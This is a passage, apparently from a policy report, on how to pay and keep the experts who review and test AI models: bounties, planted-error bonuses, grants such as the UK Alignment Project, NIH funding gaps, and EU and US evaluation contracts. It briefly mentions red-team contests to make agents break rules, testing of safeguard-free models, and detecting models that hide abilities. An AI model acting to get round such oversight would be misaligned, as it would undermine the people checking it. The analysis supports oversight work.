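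Contests can also pay for common faults, but then the payment per fault is very small. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest to make AI agents break their rules, with a prize pool of $171,800. More than 60,000 of the contestants' 1.8 million attempts succeeded, so the pool came to less than $3 per success.

These terms suit the developer, which pays only for successful attempts but also learns a great deal from 3,000 hours of failed ones, because they are evidence that the safeguard works. Confidentiality can also take away the public credit that seems to keep people sending reports to curl. A virologist who fails may do valuable work and get neither money nor a publication for it. As safeguards improve, more of the people who try will be in that position.

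### Why better AI makes careful review expensive

The same difficulty affects experts who check ordinary AI answers. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call it the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI seldom errs, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right, so it costs a lot to motivate her to check carefully.

In a simple version, a pharmacologist reviews an AI's advice on doses. A careful review takes time and effort worth c to her, the AI errs with probability p, and careful review catches a share d of the errors. Her employer cannot see how carefully she works, and pays her W only if the final answer is correct.

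If she approves everything unread, the final answer is correct with probability 1 − p. If she is careful, the probability is 1 − p + pd. Care therefore raises her chance of being paid by only pd, and is worth the effort only if

W × p × d ≥ c, which means W ≥ c / (p × d)

Suppose a careful review takes the reviewer twelve minutes, worth $20 at $100 an hour, and catches 80% of errors. She is paid for each item unless an error gets past her. If the AI errs one time in ten, the payment must be at least $250 for careful review to earn her as much as approving everything unread. If it errs one time in a hundred, the payment must be at least $2,500. At that rate, she would average $2,475 per item by approving everything unread. Careful work would earn her $2,495 less $20 of effort, which is also $2,475. The employer would be spending about $2,500 per item to get $20 of work, because nearly all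 of the payment is for answers that the AI got right by itself.

No employer would pay that. Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work says that a rational manager might delay using better AI, rely on it without review, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. Better AI can still improve the final answers, even without review. An unreviewed AI that makes one error in a hundred answers is more accurate than a reviewed one that makes ten, because catching 80% of those ten still leaves two.

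Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably weak at some tasks. Suppose all ten errors in 1,000 answers fall among 100 answers about children's doses. The employer can then pay for review of only those 100, where the AI errs one time in ten, and the total falls from about $2.5 million to about $25,000. But the employer needs experts to establish that the other 900 are safe.

### Can a cleverer contract avoid the problem?

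Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. If a reviewer's pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, her expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. They also consider any rule that rewards correct final answers, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and spot checks on a random sample. Expected pay must still rise without limit as errors disappear, but the minimum they prove grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p for a reviewer who does not mind risk. When p falls from 10% to 1%, the first minimum grows tenfold and the second doubles.

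That gap matters in practice because a buyer can pay far less than $2,500 an item by offering a bonus for a perfect batch. In a batch of 100 items with a 1% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything has a 37% chance of a perfect batch, and a careful one has an 82% chance. Careful work on the whole batch costs the reviewer $2,000, so a bonus of about $4,420 would justify it. On average, that costs the buyer $36 an item. If errors become ten times rarer, a batch ten times as large keeps the average at $36, so the cost per item rises sharply only if the batch cannot grow.

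Larger batches also have drawbacks. The careful reviewer still loses the whole bonus about one time in five, and the buyer has to know whether all 100 answers were correct. A buyer that could check this cheaply would have little need for the pharmacologist.

### Paying only for caught errors

A bounty avoids paying for reviews of the AI's correct answers. If the pharmacologist gets $2,500 only when she catches a real error, approving everything earns her nothing. She has the same incentive to be careful as before, but she collects with probability pd, or once in 125 reviews, so the average cost is $20 per review.

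Bounties make the rarity of errors the reviewer's problem instead of the buyer's. In a 40-hour week she would review 200 items and earn $4,000 on average, but one week in five she would earn nothing. If only one item in a thousand had an error, the bounty would have to be $25,000 to keep her average pay the same, and she would earn nothing in more than half of all four-week months, even if she worked full-time and carefully. Few people can live on such an irregular income, and those who can have savings or another job, as most of the people who wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam did. A reviewer who dislikes risk would also want to average more than $20 per item.

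A reviewer paid per flaw may also report errors that are not there. If reviewers did as well as the experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct scores, they would catch four or five of the ten errors in 1,000 answers and raise 99 false alarms. Only about 4% of their objections would be right, close to the rate that led curl to end its bug bounty. When errors are this rare, even honest reviewers who use no chatbots would send mostly false reports, and somebody more senior would have to sort through them.

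### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose creating errors on purpose. The buyer secretly makes the AI's answer wrong on a small share ρ of items and pays a bonus b each time the reviewer corrects one. Care then raises her expected pay by ρ × b × d per item, so the bonus needs to be only

b ≥ c / (ρ × d)

The bonus no longer depends on p, the AI's own error rate. If 5% of items contain a planted error, the bonus is $500 and the reviewer collects it about once in 25 reviews. She cannot tell which errors the buyer planted, so she has to look for every error.

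| What the buyer pays for | AI errs once in 100 answers | AI errs once in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| A correct final answer | $2,500 on nearly every review | $25,000 on nearly every review |
| A real error caught | $2,500, once in 125 reviews | $25,000, once in 1,250 reviews |
| A planted error caught (5% of items) | $500, once in 25 reviews | $500, once in 25 reviews |

The first line costs the buyer nearly the full payment on every review, while the other two cost $20 on average. With planted errors, a full-time reviewer would go without a bonus in only about one week in 3,500.

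The buyer plants an error in one of every twenty answers reviewed, which adds about 5% to the cost. Someone also has to create errors that are hard to recognise as planted. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes that people have already corrected. Past mistakes look more natural but become scarcer as the AI improves. A hospital would have to be certain that a planted overdose could never reach a patient, so the method suits tests and training data better than live care.

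The experiments in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* used existing data from an American election survey and on proteins. They involved no paid reviewers, so they relied on assumptions, not measurements, of how much reviewers' accuracy and effort would respond to pay. Under those assumptions, planting errors and choosing which items to review saved roughly 80% of the budget on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. The theory also assumes that reviewers all behave alike and know the planting rate.

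### Golden questions

Many buyers already use golden questions, which are ordinary-looking items whose answers they know. A reviewer with an AI assistant can pass these, unlike planted errors, by copying the AI's suggestion when it is correct, so the questions then measure the AI. Yin and colleagues therefore count ordinary golden questions among the schemes that fail as AI improves. A contractor on Mercor who secretly asks a chatbot can pass them the same way.

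Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study people who compare or write AI answers without such help. In their model, the company pays a base fee, plus a bonus if the worker's estimated effort on n golden questions passes a test. In ordinary statistics, the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks exponentially as n grows. Here the worker knows about the test and adjusts her effort to it, and Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the company's results and the ideal shrinks only at the rate 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts that gap by a little more than half.

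They conclude that a golden question needs a nearly certain answer and should look like the rest of the work. In an experiment on Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, questions chosen this way revealed workers' behaviour better than the usual survey method of telling people to pick a particular answer. The experiment provides evidence about real people, though not about specialists. Nearly certain answers are also hardest to find where experts matter most. Experts disputed many of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and a buyer who used such questions to set pay would sometimes fine experts for correct answers.

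### Salaries

A fixed salary spares the expert all these gambles, but it gives her no financial reason to look hard. Professional pride can partly make up for this, as it plainly does at curl. Employers who want a stronger incentive usually tie part of the pay, or the job itself, to results.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) show in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* how AI can raise the pay needed to motivate careful work. In their model, careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds with probability q, and the employer can withhold pay but cannot fine the worker. To motivate careful work, the pay for success must be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by 1 − q. AI lowers the cost of both kinds of work, but they assume it lowers the cost of careless work more. Suppose careful work used to cost a lawyer $50 of effort and careless work $30, with q at 90%. The firm had to pay at least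 $200. If AI cuts the costs to $40 and $5, the firm has to pay at least $350, even though both kinds of work have become easier.

A firm may respond by offering what Fahn and colleagues call a bad job, with low effort and low pay, which can leave both the firm and the worker worse off. Firms are less likely to do this when workers have good alternatives, because a firm that has to pay well anyway may as well ask for careful work. A fall in ordinary demand for lawyers could therefore lower the quality of their checking before it reduced their number. For those who keep good jobs, the same mechanism can raise pay. Colliard and Zhao (2025) find such an effect in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, which models a setting where better AI makes investments more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

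A buyer could pay a salary plus a bonus for each planted error the expert catches. A salaried pharmacologist is at her desk all week, so she can't use the time she saves by skimming to earn money elsewhere, and the only drawback of reading carefully is the tedium. If $4 a review makes up for that tedium, the bonus for catching a planted error can fall from $500 to $100. For 200 reviews a week, the bonuses would add about $800 to a salary of $4,000. She would still earn the $4,000 in a week when she caught nothing, and the buyer would have a running estimate of how many errors she misses. But unlike with bounties, the buyer would have to keep paying the salary when it had few answers to check.

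## Grants: the UK Alignment Project and what funding gaps do to research staff

Unlike a bounty hunter, a researcher on a grant is paid even in weeks when she finds nothing, but her pay stops when the grant ends. A prominent recent example of grant funding in AI is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It funds research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend without harmful side effects.

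### From 800 applications to 60 projects

The fund opened with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and the technology companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

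More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants first sent an outline, which reviewers judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. The institute shortlisted 101 and gave each a "research sponsor", who spent a few weeks helping to improve the plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60.

About one in 13 applicants received funding, as did six in ten of those shortlisted. Most unsuccessful applicants had therefore written only an outline, with its main parts capped at 1,200 words. This wastes much less expert time than a contest in which everyone submits finished work. However, reviewers may reject good ideas in a hurry, since the timetable gave them a week after the deadline to decide on the outlines.

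The UK government announced in February, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round would open in the summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had posted a notice on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason in the notice.

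### What the grants buy

The winners come from many disciplines. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

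Alignment research funded by grants may eventually make oversight cheaper or more reliable, but it does not keep a virologist available to test next month's model. A practising doctor with a research question about alignment could apply for a grant, but it would pay for her research, not the clinical work that keeps her competent. A government that wants medical experts to test a particular model is more likely to buy the test under a contract.

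The money is also short-term. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly and six to 24 months for projects in general. Grants can cover salaries, including for postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorate) and for the time PhD students spend on the project. They cannot cover a whole PhD or any training, because the institute expects teams to have the skills already. Career changers with no record of similar work are unlikely to win a grant. Junior researchers will still learn by working on a project, but their initial training has to come from elsewhere.

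Short projects favour people who already have a job. Several applicants pointed out that the institute wanted projects to start about two weeks after the funding agreement, which left no time to hire anyone. The institute replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetable. It also pays monthly in arrears, after progress reports, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries while it waits for the money, but a small non-profit may find that hard.

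### AI companies among the funders

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or 21% of the fund. The company says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more of the projects it has already vetted. At the average grant size, the money would pay for about 12 more projects. OpenAI's claim about selection is fairly believable because shortlisted applicants had to submit full proposals by mid-October 2025, four months before its contribution became public. Anthropic and Amazon had backed the fund from the start. Amazon's contribution included up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

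The selection rules offer some protection. Sponsors do not sit on the panel that judges proposals they helped to write, and the institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. Excluding sponsors guards against staff favouring their own applicants, but does little about a funder's preferences. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria and does not specify how much those scores count. An AI company that funds the project could use its scores to favour research that suits its own methods. One of the seven advisers who guide the fund's research focus also works at Google DeepMind.

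The grant's publication terms are another weak point. Grant holders own what they invent, but the institute decides any restrictions on publishing case by case, depending on who funds the project. A researcher who might find a serious flaw in a funder's model would want those restrictions settled before accepting the grant.

OpenAI still has much less leverage here than it had with FrontierMath, where it owned most of the problems. A company helping to pay for general research is also less troubling than one paying the auditor of its own product. But pressure may come later, because a fund that got a fifth of its money from one company, and would like more, has a reason not to embarrass that company.

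### When a laboratory's grant lapses

Nobody can yet say what happens to alignment researchers when their grants run out, because the first grants are so recent. Biomedical research has a much longer record. Its largest public funder in the US is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose main grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years. A single R01 can support a small laboratory with a professor, some postdocs and graduate students, and a technician or two.

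Professors usually apply for a renewal about a year before the grant ends. One NIH institute warns that even an application that succeeds on the first try typically takes eight to 20 months to be funded. Gaps in funding are therefore common even when the NIH approves the renewal.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied how these gaps affect the people in the laboratory. They looked only at R01s that came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018 and that the NIH eventually renewed. About one in five had a gap of more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days. The researchers used university payment records to identify everyone each laboratory had paid in the year before its grant expired, and tax and census records to trace their jobs and earnings in the United States.

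The comparison group was people in laboratories whose grants expired in the same year but continued without a gap. Tham and colleagues compared how much each group's outcomes changed after the expiry date, a method called difference-in-differences. Fixed differences between the groups, such as better-organised professors in one of them, do not distort the result, but it would be distorted if the groups' outcomes were already following different trends.

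The table shows results for about 4,200 people in laboratories with only one R01. The earnings column covers people who kept working in the United States throughout.

| Group | Rise in the share with no US job (percentage points) | Fall in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.0 | 20% |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 | 20% |
| Technicians and other staff | 2.6 | 34% |
| Professors | 0.3 (could be chance) | 5% (could be chance) |

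The rise lasted for at least the five years the data covered. About half of it came from people who were missing from the 2020 census and so had probably left the country. Most did not carry on with their research elsewhere, since 87% of the rise came from people who were not publishing either. The lower earnings of those who stayed in the country suggest that most of them did not move to better-paid jobs in industry.

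These effects do not seem to arise because weaker laboratories have more gaps and would have lost people anyway. The laboratories with gaps had, if anything, published more beforehand. When Tham and colleagues compared grants that had needed the same number of attempts to win renewal, the effect on employment was almost unchanged and the fall in earnings shrank to about 17%. In laboratories with several R01s, a gap had no effect on employment and at most a small one on earnings. If hidden weakness explained the results, it should have affected those laboratories too.

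The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Around a fifth of the 4,200 people worked in laboratories with a gap, so an effect of three percentage points amounts to only about 25 people. Allowing for statistical error, the effect could be anywhere from about one point to five.

Short gaps did at least as much damage as long ones. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the share with no US job by 4.5 points, and longer gaps raised it by 1.1. The difference could be chance, and it would be odd if shorter gaps were really worse. But the result fits what professors told Tham and colleagues in interviews. One professor's technician started looking for another job when the funding became uncertain and had moved by the time it arrived. Another professor worked at a university whose union contract required it to give staff six months' warning if their funding was not secure. Staff who get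 such a warning may leave before any gap begins.

The study probably understates the harm from unstable funding. It leaves out grants that the NIH never renewed, although only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year. Staff in the comparison group faced the same uncertainty, and some may have left because of it.

Funding gaps may also matter more now. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, reports in *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) that the NIH made 12,588 grants in 2025, down from an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade. The number of R01 grants fell by 24%. Postdocs in the laboratories these grants fund are among the people AI developers and governments would want to hire in ten years to test a model's advice on viruses. However, ITIF's figures do not show how many people have left.

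### Longer grants that tolerate failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit, funds scientists on much more generous terms than the NIH. It appoints a scientist for five years, lets her change her research plans whenever she likes, and usually renews the appointment at least once. The first review is lenient and the second depends more on results. If HHMI doesn't renew, it funds her for two more years while she looks for other money. The NIH's R01 grant pays for a specified project, and a project that fails is hard to renew.

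*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to prizewinners who resembled HHMI's appointees. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the NIH-funded prizewinners and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", meaning papers cited less often than any they had written before their appointment.

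Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as evidence that the scientists took more risks. But flops grew by about as much as total output, so a typical paper was no more likely to be a flop, which weakens that evidence. The increase is still evidence against the idea that HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do better at everything. The scientists' research topics also changed more after the appointment, and journals from a wider range of fields cited their work.

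HHMI offered its terms as a package, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Its scientists may also have had more money, attracted better students, and drawn extra citations because the appointment was prestigious. HHMI did not choose them at random, and the prizewinners used as a comparison group are only an approximate match. The study measures papers and citations, so it cannot show whether junior staff stayed longer in HHMI laboratories.

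The theory behind the study helps identify which oversight work needs such terms. Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the study, had earlier shown mathematically that a funder who wants people to explore untested ideas should tolerate early failure and reward later success. Payment by results works well when the task is familiar and its output is easy to measure. Inventing a way to test whether a model is hiding its abilities is exploration, and many attempts will fail. Regrading a thousand answers about drug doses is familiar work, and bonuses for catching planted errors suit it better.

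### When money grows faster than the number of experts

Longer grants help existing experts. A government that suddenly put a large sum into a field could not increase the number of experts as quickly, because training them takes years.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) studied this problem with American wage data. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists grows slowly when pay rises. When the government spends more, a significant part of the money therefore goes to raising existing researchers' pay. Pay rose most in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that get no public money, so they do less of it.

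Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994 and that civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, missed out on the gains. (The article also reports that "most" of the money went into higher salaries, which is stronger than Goolsbee's own summary.)

Suppose a country has 1,000 toxicologists who earn $150,000 each, and the government creates a $30 million fund to hire some of them to test AI. At the old salary, the fund could hire 200. Assume that other employers keep spending the same total on toxicologists. Assume also that each 1% rise in pay increases the number of toxicologists by 0.2% in the first year or two, and by 2% after a decade, when more students have had time to qualify. (These figures are made up for the example and do not come from Goolsbee.)

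| | Before the fund | First year or two | After a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay | $150,000 | $174,600 | $159,400 |
| Toxicologists in total | 1,000 | 1,031 | 1,129 |
| Working for the fund | 0 | 172 | 188 |
| Working elsewhere | 1,000 | 859 | 941 |

At first the fund employs 172 toxicologists, but the country has only 31 more than before. The other 141 left jobs at hospitals, drug companies and regulators. Each additional toxicologist costs the government almost $1 million a year. After a decade the cost falls to about $230,000, if the fund lasts that long and students expect it to.

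Moving toxicologists from drug companies to AI testing could still be worthwhile if testing matters more. But it does very little to maintain the profession, and hospitals that lose toxicologists may also lose the senior staff who train new ones.

The example assumes that other employers still want as many toxicologists as before. If AI led them to cut their spending on toxicologists by $30 million, the same fund would replace the lost demand, so pay would stay at $150,000 and the country would keep all 1,000. A fund for experts therefore gets better value in a profession that is losing work than in one that is busy, as long as the money arrives before people leave. Once they have changed careers and lost their skill, the fund would again have to bid for the few who remain.

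Goolsbee's finding also applies mainly to the short run and to a period when defence took much of the research budget. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examined major changes in the budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War. It found that more non-defence research funding increased innovation and business productivity in the long run, with an estimated return of 140 to 210%. Both findings can be true, since a programme can waste much of its early money on higher pay and still be worthwhile after a decade or two.

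The Alignment Project is probably too small to affect pay much. Its £27 million (about $36 million) is roughly what Mercor paid its contractors every 16 days in the first half of 2026.

### Experts who have another employer

The professors in Tham and colleagues' study are a better guide to hospital doctors than the postdocs. A gap had no measurable effect on the professors, presumably because most had long-term university jobs. A hospital pharmacologist who spends one day a week on a grant to test AI is in a similar position. When the grant lapses, she goes back to five days of hospital work, which maintains her clinical skills. But she no longer contributes her knowledge of how models fail to AI oversight, and it may be hard to get her back if the hospital has given her other duties on that day.

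Postdocs and technicians had no such job to return to. A young biologist working full-time in a university group that tests models and an alignment researcher on a one-year contract would be just as vulnerable to a funding gap. Grants that pay for a day a week from people with secure jobs are therefore the safest, but they train the fewest beginners.

Some people who lose a grant could now join the AI companies that are hiring researchers away from universities, which few biologists could do between 2005 and 2018. They would probably avoid the 20% fall in earnings and keep their skills, but overseers outside those companies would lose their help. A hospital job is a good fallback only while hospitals want as many pharmacologists as they do today.

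### Length, renewal and bridge funding

Longer grants mean fewer renewals, and each renewal risks a funding gap. Suppose one renewal in five involves a gap, as with the R01s, and every application eventually succeeds. A researcher on five-year grants renews once in ten years and has an 80% chance of avoiding a gap. With two-year grants she renews four times and her chance falls to 41%. With one-year grants it is 13%.

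Longer grants support fewer people at once. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £27 million pays for 270 researchers for one year or 54 for five. A five-year AI project may also be out of date after two years. HHMI funds people and lets them change projects, which seems to suit AI better than a long grant for a fixed plan.

Deciding on renewals early would cost a funder almost nothing. If staff begin to leave when they get six months' warning, a renewal in the last month comes too late to keep them. A funder could decide a year before a grant ends and publish the dates of its next rounds. The Alignment Project has so far done the opposite, promising a summer round and then dropping it. Its grant holders can ask for extra money, but the institute does not guarantee any.

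Bridge funding pays salaries between two grants. Tham and colleagues' results for laboratories with several R01s suggest that a second source of money protects people well, though they did not test bridge funding directly. The typical laboratory with one R01 spent about $13,900 a month on pay, so covering an 88-day gap would cost about $40,000. If one renewal in five has a gap, the average cost is about $8,000 per renewal, less than 1% of what a typical R01 pays over its lifetime.

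The real cost would be higher because nobody knows during a gap which laboratories will regain their grants, so a bridge fund would also support many that never do. Some universities already offer bridge money, but professors told Tham and colleagues that the sums are usually too small to save jobs. A grants administrator said the money is easier to get for one-off purchases, such as equipment, than for salaries.

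To keep staff from leaving early, the funder would have to promise bridge funding before the gap begins. It could include six months of salary in every grant, paid if renewal fails or comes late. If a team used all of it, this would add 10% to the salary bill of a five-year grant, 25% to that of a two-year grant, and 100% to that of a six-month grant. For a six-month project, the funder might as well offer a one-year grant from the start.

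## Government contracts: AI evaluation tenders and US Air Force research awards

When a government needs particular models tested, it usually contracts for the tests instead of funding researchers' own projects. The European Union has used such contracts to get expert help enforcing its AI Act, which includes rules for developers of general-purpose AI models.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those rules. It can evaluate a developer's model, ask the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability. In 2025 it invited outside organisations to bid for contracts worth €9.08 million to help with this work. Bids were due by 25 August, and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

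### Six contracts

The AI Office divided the tender into six lots that organisations could bid for separately. The values below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an adviser to companies that bid for EU contracts. The last column assumes that every contract lasts three years, like the two described below.

| Lot | Value | Average per year |
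|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | €600,000 |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | €667,000 |
| Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million | €600,000 |
| Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | €400,000 |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | €400,000 |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 |

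The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar work for the first five lots. The contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could come about and set thresholds for concern, so that they know what to test. For example, a model adds little danger if it helps with a step that attackers already find easy.

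Next, the contractors build new tests that stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. Keeping the new tests private avoids doubts like those that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised. The contractors also write a standard testing procedure and brief the AI Office regularly on new models and dangers.

The AI Office can order larger jobs when it needs them, such as red-teaming or an uplift study. An uplift study typically compares how well one group of people does a task with an AI model and how well another group does it with only ordinary tools, such as a search engine.

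### Who won

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names as partners SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors provide expertise in threat modelling, CBRN weapons and test engineering. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it does the red-teaming.

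SecureBio will supply its existing Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests to fill gaps, and measure how well human experts do on them (SecureBio, 2026). Without the experts' scores, the AI Office could not tell whether a model that gets 40% of the questions right does better or worse than a virologist.

SecureBio had already won a contract for similar tests from the US government's AI testing centre. A second customer should make its income steadier, and governments save money if they don't each pay for the same test from scratch. But if SecureBio overlooks a danger, both governments may miss it.

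The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot and is working with several research organisations and with academics from Leiden and Oxford. Its project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

SamuelK had complained that AI tenders kept going to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and said every bidder needed at least one significant earlier project to cite. His company sells help with bids, so it gains if bidding looks difficult. The results only partly support his complaint. Technopolis had an existing relationship with the AI Office, but the CBRN lot went to specialists in AI safety and biological threats.

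The requirement for an earlier project is a sensible way to avoid incompetent suppliers, but it also makes it hard for a group of hospital toxicologists to win a first contract, however much they know about poisons.

### Employees and contractors

The AI Office also employs more than 140 people of its own, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more posts for 2027, if the budget allows, including jobs for lawyers and for people with expertise in both AI and CBRN or cyber risks. Contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six.

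A regulator that buys most of its tests still needs some experts on staff to judge whether the tests are good. A one-year contract gives a specialist little reason to leave a permanent job, though the possibility of six years makes it more attractive.

Britain also buys evaluations from outside, although its AI Security Institute has a large staff. DSIT, the government department that runs the institute, received 18 bids for one such contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, according to its notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Rethink Priorities UK won the contract, which had an initial estimated value of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million.

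Quality counted for 70% of the marks, price for 20% and social value for 10%. If the cheapest bid gets all 20 marks for price and a bid costing 25% more gets 16, the more expensive bidder can make up the difference by scoring about six percentage points higher on quality. These weights therefore give bidders little reason to hire cheaper, less experienced people, provided the officials marking the bids can recognise quality.

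In 2025 DSIT also planned to pay an outside organisation £720,000 to find, employ and pay the specialists and other staff who produce the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks. This brings in specialists quickly, but they work for that organisation and may leave when the report is finished.

### Testing by agreement in the United States

The US testing centre depends on developers' consent. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department.

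In May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The new agreements let the centre test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. These versions are useful because a model that refuses to discuss a virus may still contain a lot of information about it. Testers who see only the refusals can't tell how much an attacker would learn by getting past them.

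The centre wants experts in computer security and biosecurity, computational and structural biologists, and AI engineers and researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (December 2025). It offers federal jobs, guest research positions and collaborations with non-profits.

CAISI has little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 budget at $15 million because it counts part of a loan from a government technology fund. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

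IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything in the government's AI plan. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, including a salary of $195,200. It adds 10% for overheads, then budgets 10% of the resulting sum for outside contractors and grants and 8% for computing. At those rates, $10 million would pay for about 22 employees and provide about $850,000 for contractors and grants, while the full $84 million would pay for about 185 employees and provide $7.1 million.

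At $350,000 per person, the European CBRN contract would fund the equivalent of only about two full-time people, spread across six organisations. Costs in Europe may be lower, but the contract clearly funds part of many experts' time rather than a large team.

IFP expects the centre to need fewer engineers once it has built its first tests, because the tests could last many years without major updates. That seems optimistic, because Humanity's Last Exam stayed hard for about two years, and more than a third of FrontierMath's problems needed correction or removal. If the centre budgeted as though the hard work ended with the first set of tests, it would let its experts go just before it needed them again.

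Congress has considered a modest increase. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed authorising $100 million a year instead and removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both proposals and acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

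The centre can stretch its budget by borrowing people. IFP suggests temporarily borrowing staff from agencies that do not ask for reimbursement, and using a law that lets the government bring in people from universities and elsewhere. Like the professors with NIH grants, borrowed experts have a job to return to. But the lending agency loses their work and can recall them. IFP does not think borrowing could support even a small version of the centre.

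### Instability at the American centre

Money is only part of the centre's difficulty in keeping experts. In April 2026 the government appointed a new director, Collin Burns, and removed him four days later. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models in June. It also reports that the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict two Anthropic models. A scientist who leaves a university post for this work also gives up publications if her results stay secret, and she may doubt that anyone will act on them.

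Former officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported a plan to move three senior officials there. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Critics fear politicians could soften findings to please the AI industry, which outsiders would struggle to detect while the assessments remained unpublished.

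### Security clearances

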